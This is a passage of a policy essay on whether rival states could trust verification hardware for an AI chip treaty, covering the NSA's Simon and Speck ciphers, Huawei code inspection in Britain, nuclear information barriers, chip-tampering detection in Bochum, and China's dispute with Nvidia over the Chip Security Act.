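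The ciphers were public, and anybody could program them. Each repeats a short scrambling step, called a round, many times. Reviewers asked for the design rationale, the document in which designers normally list the attacks they tried and explain their choices. They particularly wanted to know how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds. Cryptographers attack a cipher by first breaking versions with fewer rounds, and the security margin is the share of rounds that no attack has reached. If a cipher has 40 rounds and the best attack breaks 30, the margin is 25 percent. A designer who knew a better attack than the public did could choose a number of rounds that looked safe but was not.

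The NSA's representatives first said it was not their job to provide a design rationale for Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers the agency had designed. In 2017 they issued a document presented as a design rationale, which mostly cited other people's published analysis. It claimed security margins (the share of a cipher's rounds that attacks do not reach) averaging about 30 percent and never below 25. Reviewers used the document's own figures to calculate margins of 12.5 to 27.8 percent for every version of Simon except the smallest, and at most 18.2 percent for Speck. The agency replied that the reviewers had misread the document, and halved one of the estimates they had used.

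The NSA also did not answer whether it had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics published later, or whether it knew of others. It did tell the ISO group that it knew of no technique that would let it or anybody else exploit the ciphers. That assurance covers the full ciphers but not attacks on shortened versions, which reviewers could have used to judge how thin the security margin was.

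National standards bodies voted on drafts three times. Counting only yes and no votes, the results were 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8 in favor, all close to the required two thirds. In April 2018, the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted 8 to 4 to cancel the project, with 4 abstentions. The group recorded that its decision was not a judgment on the security of the algorithms. StandICT.eu's *Information security — Lightweight cryptography* lists three other ciphers in the current standard.

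Ashur and Luykx took part in the process and sided with the critics, so an account by NSA staff might present the agency's conduct more favourably. Part of ISO also accepted the two ciphers, and in November 2018 the organisation published standards for using them in radio tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. Still, governments allied with the United States refused an American design they could read in full, because the designers would not share what they knew about breaking it.

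### Britain reads Huawei's source code

British telephone companies had bought large amounts of equipment from Huawei, and in November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where British specialists could examine its products. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and an outside auditor checked each year that Huawei's headquarters in China was not interfering. Officials from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped decide what the staff examined. A Huawei executive was deputy chair of the centre's oversight board.

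Britain was running a rival's equipment and wanted to know whether it had hidden functions. China would be in the same position with American chips.

The staff could read Huawei's *source code*, the instructions as programmers write them, but telephone equipment runs *binaries*, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source. To show that the two corresponded, the centre had to build the software from the source code in Banbury and compare the result with what Huawei shipped from China. The board calls a match *binary equivalence*.

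By the end of 2018, Huawei's source code had been matched to its compiled software for only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, in a version that no British operator could install. Huawei's build computers held leftovers from earlier projects, and some of its compilers produced different output from the same source. The HCSEC Oversight Board accepted in its *Annual Report 2019* that nobody could be confident that the code examined in Banbury was the code running in British networks. It could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

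The centre's 38 employees completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. That is some evidence against a deliberate backdoor, though with so many flaws a planted one would be hard to tell from a mistake.

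A year later the results were better. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre had matched eight builds, but each had needed a special effort. The centre also had to analyse five versions of a single 5G base station for four operators. It had found a flaw serious enough that officials delayed giving Huawei the full details until British networks had dealt with it. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board described the progress on matching code as in line with expectations but saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

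In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could, under certain conditions, keep using vendors it considered high-risk. For Huawei, these conditions included the continued work of the centre that examined its equipment. In May the United States tightened its sanctions to restrict Huawei's use of American technology in its chips. Huawei was already replacing American components, and the centre expected to need more effort to examine the redesigned hardware. In July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre said the American rules would impair its ability to provide enough assurance for some products.

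Britain expelled Huawei after US sanctions changed the company's products and made much of what inspectors had learned about the old ones useless, not because it had discovered a backdoor. Pressure from Washington and unease in Parliament probably mattered as well. Under an AI treaty, much of what inspectors knew would likewise become outdated whenever a chipmaker released a new generation of chips.

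### TikTok's offer of American code review

The United States received a comparable offer from a Chinese company. TikTok, the video app, belongs to ByteDance, a company based in China, and American officials feared that Beijing could use it to collect data on Americans or to influence what they watched. After long negotiations, TikTok made its last proposal in August 2022. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the main terms:

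- A separate American subsidiary would run the service, with key managers whom the government approved.
- ByteDance would lose access to most personal data about American users, apart from certain exceptions.
- The American company Oracle would inspect the source code, including the algorithm that chooses videos.
- Under certain circumstances the government could order TikTok to shut down the American service, a power that TikTok called a "kill switch".

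The government refused because some data would still reach China, ByteDance would still influence the American service, and officials did not trust the company to comply in good faith. They also doubted that they had the visibility and resources to monitor it. TikTok's own lawyers described the platform as "millions of lines of software code", according to CBS News, and ByteDance's engineers kept changing it.

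In April 2024 a US law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app. An appeals court upheld the law that December. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *National Security Update* (2024), the judges deferred to the government's view that the proposed safeguards were inadequate, and cited China's record of cyberattacks and its use of law to manipulate private companies. The Chinese government had vowed to block a sale of the algorithm. President Trump later postponed enforcement several times while his officials negotiated a transfer to new owners.

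Washington turned down TikTok's offer of code inspection, local operation and an off switch because the app's owner remained subject to Chinese law. Chinese officials could use the same argument against an American chipmaker, however much source code it disclosed. The comparison has limits, since a video app can influence public opinion in a way that a chip's firmware cannot. A location check also does much less than a video platform, so inspectors would have less to examine.

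### Access to the design, and money

Access to Huawei's source code helped Britain. Operators learned of hundreds of flaws and could fix them, and the government kept using the equipment for a decade with a fair idea of its faults. Reading the code also revealed the problem of matching it to the product, a problem Huawei had denied when the centre first raised many of the underlying defects in 2016. To check a chip's firmware, Chinese engineers would need its source code, the exact compiler and settings, and permission to rebuild it and compare the fingerprint with the one Nvidia had signed. This is realistic if Nvidia keeps its build process in order, because firmware for a single function is small compared with the software in a 5G base station.

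This kind of inspection covers one version at a time. Britain's inspectors depended on Huawei to deliver equipment, and in 2020 it was late on six of their nine hardware requests. Inspectors also can't tell from a design who has the designer's secrets, such as the number d in Dual_EC.

Commercial interests make several of these cases hard to interpret. China's TCM protected Chinese computers from a foreign design and also gave Chinese firms a market. When China promoted its own encryption for wireless networks, the US government complained that a mandatory Chinese standard would keep foreign companies out, and China dropped the requirement. ISO rejected the technology in 2006, and Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) notes that Chinese companies could have earned licence fees if it had become a world standard. Microsoft's *Governments recognize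 the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) welcomed the vote for TPM 2.0 as a landmark for security, but Microsoft also had an interest in selling Windows in China.

A government with purely commercial motives would drop its objections once its own companies had a share of the business. China did so only partly with the TPM. It voted for the new version and its leading technology company joined the board, but it continued to develop its own module. That pattern fits a wish for independence at least as well as protectionism.

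Commercial interests explain less of the dispute over Simon and Speck. The NSA was not selling the ciphers, though it wanted manufacturers to include them so that the Pentagon could buy suitable equipment. The objecting governments had no large industry to protect from them. Their refusal is therefore the clearest evidence in this record that distrust of a designer can be enough to get a published design rejected. These governments also share intelligence with the United States, and Beijing would start with more suspicion than they did.

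## Tests of joint construction and of finding hidden changes in chips

Britain examined Huawei's equipment after Huawei had designed and built it. Weapons scientists have instead tried having both sides agree on an instrument before anyone builds it. The longest attempt grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran from 1996 to 2002. Its aim was to let the agency's inspectors confirm that a sealed canister held plutonium from a weapons programme. A full measurement would have revealed warhead secrets, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the two countries to pass on.

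The politics changed, and the initiative ended with only a draft agreement. Scientists kept working on the detector, and in June 2009 a Russian laboratory showed a working version, called the AVNG, to American observers.

### A detector that the host built

The AVNG measured plutonium in sealed canisters with a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector. The two sides had agreed on three questions:

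- Does the canister contain plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1? Plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240.
- Is there more than 2 kilograms of plutonium?

An information barrier kept the readings inside a shielded room, and lamps outside turned green or red. Smith and MacArthur (2019) write in *AVNG*, a guide to the project's literature, that all three parties worked on the first design. The United States paid for the machine, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built it.

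The host would therefore have measured its own plutonium with its own detector. The American experts knew the plans well because the two sides had spent years discussing the design, parts purchases and test results at joint meetings. But they still needed some assurance that the finished machine would not show a green light for the wrong canister.

The AVNG had an open mode for plutonium that was not secret, in which a monitor outside the barrier showed detailed measurements that observers could compare with the known contents. In secure mode, only the lamps worked. But a rigged detector could measure correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the design dealt with this. A control computer used sensors to detect the type of container and whether the doors were shut, and it determined whether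 the monitor could work. A second computer ran the detectors and calculated the results. It sent these to the control computer but received nothing back, so it had no signal indicating whether the canister was secret.

This separation does not fully solve the problem, because the second computer still receives readings of the plutonium's own radiation, and a rigged program might recognise the test sources from them. To rule this out, the verifier would have to read the program or bring test sources that the builder had never measured. To make checking easier, the Russians wrote short routines that each did one job and assembled the electronics from a standard series of modules. However, the test sources all came from Russia, where the Mayak plant produced them and another institute measured and sealed them. American scientists confirmed from the measurement data that the sources matched their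 certificates.

### Three days in Sarov

During the demonstration, the AVNG stood in a secure area, and the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere with a telephone line to the operators. Russian staff took measurements in the mornings and filmed everything continuously. In the afternoons, the Americans watched the film with Russian experts. To check that each film was recorded that day, the Americans handed over an unpredictable object every morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the film. They also telephoned requests to "smile and wave at the camera" and noted the time.

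Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the lamps showed the correct result in every run. A 3.5-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.07 was expected to pass all three tests, and it lit three green lamps. A one-kilogram source with the same ratio was expected to fail on mass, and a one-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25 was expected to fail on both mass and ratio. They also tested a decoy that contained no plutonium but gave off neutrons from californium and gamma rays from europium.

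On the third day the operators filled in the groove that marked a canister as unclassified, removed the monitor and measured the same source in secure mode. This was the only run that imitated the inspection of a secret item. The scientists had also made a fourth source with 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, which put it on both limits, but none of the listed runs used it. The demonstration did not show how often the lamps would be wrong for items close to a limit, where a treaty dispute would be most likely.

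The operators then opened a door in secure mode, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut down as designed. These tests addressed the host's worry that secrets might leak. None of them checked whether the Americans would notice a rigged machine. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a design and build it, but weak evidence that the verifier could catch a dishonest builder.

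American laboratories had earlier built their own system to support the initiative, and Russian experts came to see it. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the visitors chose which sample the system would measure a second time, and that afterwards they could examine the equipment up close and question the technical staff. In Sarov, by contrast, the Americans saw the finished AVNG only on film.

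### The cost of designing together

The two sides published joint technical requirements in July 2001 and demonstrated the detector eight years later. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, calls that much too long. His laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, took part in the work. The experts met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and could write to each other freely, but he thinks they should have talked more. Many of them left during the project, and their successors had to catch up. He also attributes some of the delay to budgets and policymakers.

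Luke nevertheless concludes that adversaries can design a measuring system together if they are willing to put in a great deal of work. The Russian information barrier turned out much like the ones American laboratories had built in the 1990s, although the Russians relied more on software. Luke attributes the similarity to both countries wanting to hide the same facts about plutonium. In another joint project, Sandia National Laboratories worked with a second Russian weapons laboratory on a detector for uranium, plutonium and high explosives.

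Luke names conditions that would be hard to meet in an AI treaty. The AVNG team had three fixed questions and could assume from the start that the answers needed protection, so nobody had to argue about what was secret. The United States and China have not agreed on any question that they would use a counter or a chip to answer, and Luke advises each side to work separately until they do. A chipmaker would also bring out several generations in eight years, so a joint design that depended on one generation would be out of date before anybody could use it.

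He also assumes that the host will supply the equipment even after a joint design, because only the host can ensure that it meets a nuclear site's safety and security rules. Hosts have made exceptions for CargoScan and the CORRTEX cable, but those instruments did not have to process a secret measurement inside the host's own weapons complex. If data centres followed the AVNG pattern, China would build the counter for western China and the United States would build the one for Texas, so each verifier would risk receiving forged readings.

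### Britain and Norway play rivals

Britain and Norway studied trust in equipment by acting out an inspection. Their working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes work that began in 2007. This work was the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to develop verification together. The British experts came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads, and the Norwegians came from civilian and defence research laboratories.

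In an exercise at a real Atomic Weapons Establishment facility in December 2010, Britain played the nuclear state "Torland" and Norway played inspectors from "Luvania". The organisers told the host to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The inspectors had to understand how warheads would pass through a storage building, choose seals for the containers and plan where to put a radiation detector with an information barrier.

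The inspectors largely failed. The host withheld the building's plans and described its purpose ambiguously, and the inspectors misunderstood the description. The host would not discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal or a detector would work on them. They also knew too little about the room to rule out the host feeding the detector a false signal, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Fire and explosives rules cut their time and hampered their communication.

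The exercise showed that taking the instrument apart is not enough, because even a perfect detector can give a wrong answer if the host controls what reaches it. The verifier can rule that out only by knowing the room the detector is in. Similarly, American engineers could vouch for every circuit in a chip counter in a Chinese data centre and still not know whether all the racks were connected to it.

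Norway and the United Kingdom recommend several visits before inspections start, detailed procedures and clear definitions of the terms each site uses. They also recommend that both sides control the equipment during installation, use and removal. The two governments suggest that states exchange some classified information, such as details of a site's physical protection, where the host can adjust its security to make up for the disclosure. They found that a cooperative host helped, but that only unambiguous procedures could protect either side if the other changed its behaviour.

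Meanwhile, the British and Norwegian teams were building an information barrier together. Norway could not lawfully learn weapons secrets, so they used none at any stage. For the same reason, they began with cobalt-60 as a stand-in for plutonium, according to the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*. The later version compared the ratio of two plutonium isotopes in a sample with an agreed limit. It was light, ran on batteries and used commercially available parts, and the designers published its circuit diagrams and software.

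In the autumn of 2012 the teams tried the barrier at Dounreay in Scotland, on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, watched. The teams then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. The results let them estimate how often the lamp would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory. The tests did not measure whether one partner could make a change without the other noticing.

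Britain and Norway are also allies, so participants in their exercises were acting out distrust. The working paper reports six student exercises, designed with King's College London, on what makes inspectors confident. Some participants came from universities in Russia and the United States, but students risk much less than governments do. At a workshop in 2011, experts from the United States and 12 states without nuclear weapons agreed that the technology still needed major development before all parties could have confidence in it.

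### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

Neither the AVNG nor the British and Norwegian barrier settled who should make the part that handles the secret measurement. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting that part between the two sides. The host supplies the circuits that process the measurement, and the inspecting side supplies the firmware that runs on them. Each side also supplies its own circuits for communicating the result, and these never handle the secret data.

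When the host supplies the processor and the inspector writes the firmware, the host need not fear a foreign transmitter in the hardware. The host still has to check the firmware for anything that could smuggle data into the result, and the inspector still faces the risk that the processor does not run the firmware faithfully.

With Nvidia chips in China, the verifier's side would supply both the hardware and the code. The Sandia pattern would be easier to follow with a monitoring box outside the chip, where a Chinese-made board could run code that American engineers had written and Chinese engineers had read. The Sandia proposal is a design concept, and its authors all work at one American laboratory.

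### A detector with a 1970s processor

However the two sides divide the construction, one of them has to take a processor on trust. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, looked for a processor that neither side could have tampered with for use in warhead inspections. They argue that thirty years of research had produced no information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector, because nobody could show that modern electronics contain no hidden switches.

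They built their detector around the MOS 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s, in an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Nobody making chips for home computers then could have planned to defeat a warhead inspection that had not been invented. The chip is simple, with 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed it and reconstructed its whole circuit. The detector's program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough that an inspector could read it line by line.

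Their device does not answer questions about mass or isotopes. It compares an item with a template, which is a recording of a trusted reference warhead, for example one that inspectors have picked at random from a missile. It counts 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorts them by energy into 12 bins and calculates

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T,

where M is the count in a bin and T is the count that the template predicts. Suppose the template predicts 10,000 in one bin. A reading of 10,100 is an ordinary random fluctuation and adds 1 to the total. A reading of 11,000 adds 100, which is the limit that Kütt and Glaser chose for rejecting an item.

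Researchers took 150 measurements of a cobalt source that represented the genuine warhead, and 150 of the same source with a weak caesium source added. The two sets of χ² values did not overlap. A modern detector produced essentially the same spectrum as the Apple.

The sources were small laboratory samples, and no one tried to fool the device. The researchers set the limit arbitrarily, and real parties would have to negotiate it. The template contains sensitive information that someone has to store. The argument from age also covers only the old components, and Kütt and Glaser designed two new plug-in cards, one holding a commercial power module and the other the converter that turns each pulse into a number. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector would need proof that a particular chip was old or matched the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into dating the parts and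 checking them with high-resolution X-ray microscopy.

Old electronics might serve in a separate monitor if the job is slow enough, though age cannot make an AI chip itself trustworthy. The Apple needs about 50 microseconds to record one event as a single byte, which limits it to 20,000 bytes a second. A 400-gigabit-per-second network cable carries 50 billion bytes a second, 2.5 million times as much, so a 1970s processor could not inspect the traffic between AI chips. It could record readings from a power meter. Baker and colleagues include power measurement among their checks from outside the chip, although an inspector would learn much less from power readings than from the traffic.

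### Comparing a chip with its design files

If the parties have to use modern chips, they can try to inspect them. In the best-documented blind test, Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, looked for differences between finished chips and their design files. The team presented the experiment in 2023, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes it.

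The researchers used four chips from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. A colleague, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips for his doctorate and still had the design files. He could not alter the finished chips, so he altered the files. This works equally well for a comparison, since the researchers only have to find where file and chip disagree. They did not know what he had changed or where.

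The search went as follows:

1. The team stripped each chip down to its lowest layers with chemical and mechanical methods.
2. An electron microscope took thousands of pictures. The image of the 65-nanometre chip combines 4,225 of them.
3. Software laid the pictures over the design file and compared them one *standard cell* at a time. A standard cell is a small block of circuitry that carries out one logical operation.

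| Generation | Changes missed |
|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 0 |
| 65 nanometres | 0 |
| 40 nanometres | 0 |
| 28 nanometres | 3 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The software also flagged 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million across all four chips. Puschner described the results as grounds for cautious optimism.

All three misses were on the newest chip, which suggests that the method works less well as circuits shrink, but with only one chip per generation, the cause is uncertain. Dirt also affected the results, because at 28 nanometres a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells. Becker expects better results from a clean room and from microscopes made for photographing chips.

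In the earlier example of 100 counters, engineers who recognised 37 of 40 changes would have about a 65 percent chance of catching the tampering, compared with 68 percent if they missed none. Destroying a random sample of chips could therefore work nearly as well as the theory assumes, as long as the chips are from these older generations and the engineers have a trustworthy design file for comparison.

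### From 28 nanometres to an AI chip

Current AI chips are much denser than anything in the Bochum test. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors and is made with a 5-nanometre-class process. If such a chip had a billion standard cells, which is probably an underestimate, the software would flag more than 300,000 unchanged cells at the Bochum rate of false alarms. Engineers would have to look at each one to find a real change. The rate would probably be higher than in the Bochum test because the circuits are smaller.

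A narrower search would be easier. If the circuit that holds the key and signs the statements had 100,000 cells, the same rate would give about 33 false alarms, which a few engineers could check by hand. They would still miss a hidden function elsewhere on the chip, so a host that fears a remote shutdown would want the other parts checked too.

The inspectors in Bochum had design files that they trusted, so their experiment resembled a designer checking a factory it suspects. A rival state would suspect the designer. If Nvidia gave Beijing its design files and a sample chip matched them, Chinese engineers would know that the factory had followed the design, but they would still have to search the design for a hidden function. If the files left out a function that was in the chip, the comparison would reveal the difference, unless the engineers mistook it for a false alarm.

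Without the design files, Chinese engineers could photograph several chips and compare them, but this would reveal only a chip that differed from the rest of its batch. They could also try to reconstruct the circuit from the pictures, as hobbyists did with the 6502 processor, but the H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors. American inspectors looking at a Huawei chip would face the same choice.

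Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around checks both on the chip and outside it until research makes substantial progress. They want expert teams to attack each proposed mechanism before a treaty relies on it, and pilot projects to try it out. The experiments with plutonium detectors brought rivals together but did not involve AI chips, and the Bochum team inspected modern chips without a rival taking part. American and Chinese engineers did not work on the same chip in any of these tests.

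## China's response to Nvidia chips and the American tracking bill, 2025–2026

In May 2025, American lawmakers proposed requiring advanced AI chips sold abroad to include location verification. Eleven weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors. This dispute is the closest there has been to a real test of how Beijing would respond to a verification mechanism built only by Americans.

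This episode is a flawed test of whether rival states would trust verification that one country built alone. The check was meant to keep chips out of China, and Washington was not asking China to agree to anything. Beijing was also building up its own chip industry and negotiating with Washington over trade, so it had reasons besides distrust to turn Nvidia away.

### The bill and the summons

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed computer chips as a physicist, told Reuters shortly before the bill appeared that he wanted rules to track chips after their sale and to stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. He said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

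Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) linked it to reports that controlled chips were reaching China. The bill's original text, reproduced on congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in the chips it covered. The bill did not include a power to shut chips down.

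The dispute centred on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and devices and use them to switch on cameras or send data back. It suggested that people in key confidential positions could use Chinese chips and operating systems. The same week, the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

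The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), an article in a newsletter on Chinese policy, translates the notice. To justify the summons, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

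The claim about lawmakers was accurate. The claim about tracking also had a public basis, since Foster and the experts Reuters interviewed had said much the same. The claim about remote shutdown had less support. Foster had proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting, but that does not show that Nvidia had built this function into the H20.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). This could be true even of a chip that can take part in a location check, because a signed reply gives nobody control over the chip. Nvidia's answer therefore addressed shutdown more directly than tracking.

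State media took up the regulator's case the next day, when the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded convincing proof of security from Nvidia in a commentary. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that a hardware backdoor could let someone shut down an H20 remotely. It added that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly and that consumers could choose not to buy it. State media described what a backdoor could do, and the regulator relied on statements by Americans. Neither cited a test that had found a backdoor in an H20, though China had the engineers and resources to attempt such a test.

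### Purchases after the summons

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs estimates that Nvidia's likely fine for the violations at issue would be no more than 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The regulator had opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023, and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from Micron, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

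Officials pressured Nvidia's customers that summer, though the company did not face a formal review. In August 2025 they reportedly urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the internet regulator reportedly told large technology firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese customs officials reportedly told importers in January 2026 that the H200 could not enter the country, but later that month Beijing reportedly cleared a first batch for a few large companies.

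American records show that little trade followed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. In August, according to The Standard, Nvidia said its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero.

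These figures count export licences that Washington granted, which buyers can leave unused. They do not show how many chips Tencent or Alibaba ordered, or how much of the delay came from Chinese officials, American conditions or the buyers themselves.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia also presented Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers could use to monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae, the company confirmed that the tool could report which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

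On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to run the previously optional software, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It would let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also planned to inspect some sites in person after delivery.

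Within a year, Nvidia turned a voluntary tool into a requirement for some foreign customers, under pressure from Congress but without any new law. A Chinese ministry that accepted a monitoring function on the promise that it was optional would have to consider this precedent. The requirement does not apply to American cloud companies, so it is not an example of reciprocity either.

### What the 2026 bill would require

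In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that is looser than the original. It defines a security mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that can be used to reliably verify whether a chip has reached a prohibited destination. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms.

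A legal attestation is a company's formal declaration of where its chips are. Unlike attestation by a chip, it involves no circuit or secret key, so the Commerce Department could satisfy the law with paperwork and site visits, without adding a new function to any chip. The department could also choose timing signals.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the deadlines with those in the May 2025 bill. She says she has no legal background but quotes the text at length.

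| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rules for reporting diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the study |

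If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and the department used all the time allowed, the basic mechanisms would arrive in December 2027 and the stronger ones about three years after that. Rehman also objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, which gives a smuggler time to move chips back before an inspector arrives.

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as published by Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, would have required a licence holder to report to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security after obtaining credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or suffered tampering. The 2026 text sets a much lower threshold: the rules must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. If the Commerce Department chose timing signals, a test that chips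 often fail even when they have not been diverted, the bureau could receive many reports about chips that never moved.

The bureau could also ask companies that make, sell or transfer the chips for information, even if those companies need no licence. The bill would allow but not require it to record every exported chip's location and user. CBO expects the work to need ten extra employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. Such a small staff for a system covering every advanced chip sold abroad suggests that exporters would do most of the checking and the bureau would deal with the exceptions.

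The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would also leave the audits to American companies, recognising audits and certifications by entities headquartered in the United States. Washington was evidently reluctant to depend on a foreign auditor, even for chips in friendly countries. It would have to give up that preference in a treaty that relied on Chinese inspectors or a Chinese chipmaker's certificates.

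### Objections from industry, and Foster's licence plan

Chip companies have opposed the bill on technical grounds. According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, and other trade groups asked the House committee in July 2025 for a full review of feasibility and standards before it legislated. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a compulsory location function would create security holes in American and allied systems too.

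Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster says the company's representatives privately took a different view. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster is promoting a bill, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had by then released software that could identify which country a chip was in. The CAIS Action Fund, a lobbying group that supports the bill, points out that the trade associations oppose deploying location checks and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the checks.

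The gap between the two positions also matters for China. If a chipmaker tells a lawmaker that it can build a function but lets its trade association call that function infeasible, the company will find it harder to persuade a foreign regulator that the chip does nothing else.

Another objection is that tracked chips would drive customers away. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He voted for the measure and now considers it a mistake. The comparison supports the claim that export restrictions can create competitors, but American satellites lost customers because of paperwork and delays, not because buyers suspected a hidden function.

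*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a draft of the bill that barred features able to disable a chip without due process. The draft also postponed more invasive tools, such as those that slow a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before it connected. This revives the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act omitted. As with the 5G researchers' lease, an American office that issued the licences could withhold them from a foreign data centre during a crisis.

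### The bill's status on 3 December 2026

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 3 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises military spending, which Congress almost always passes.

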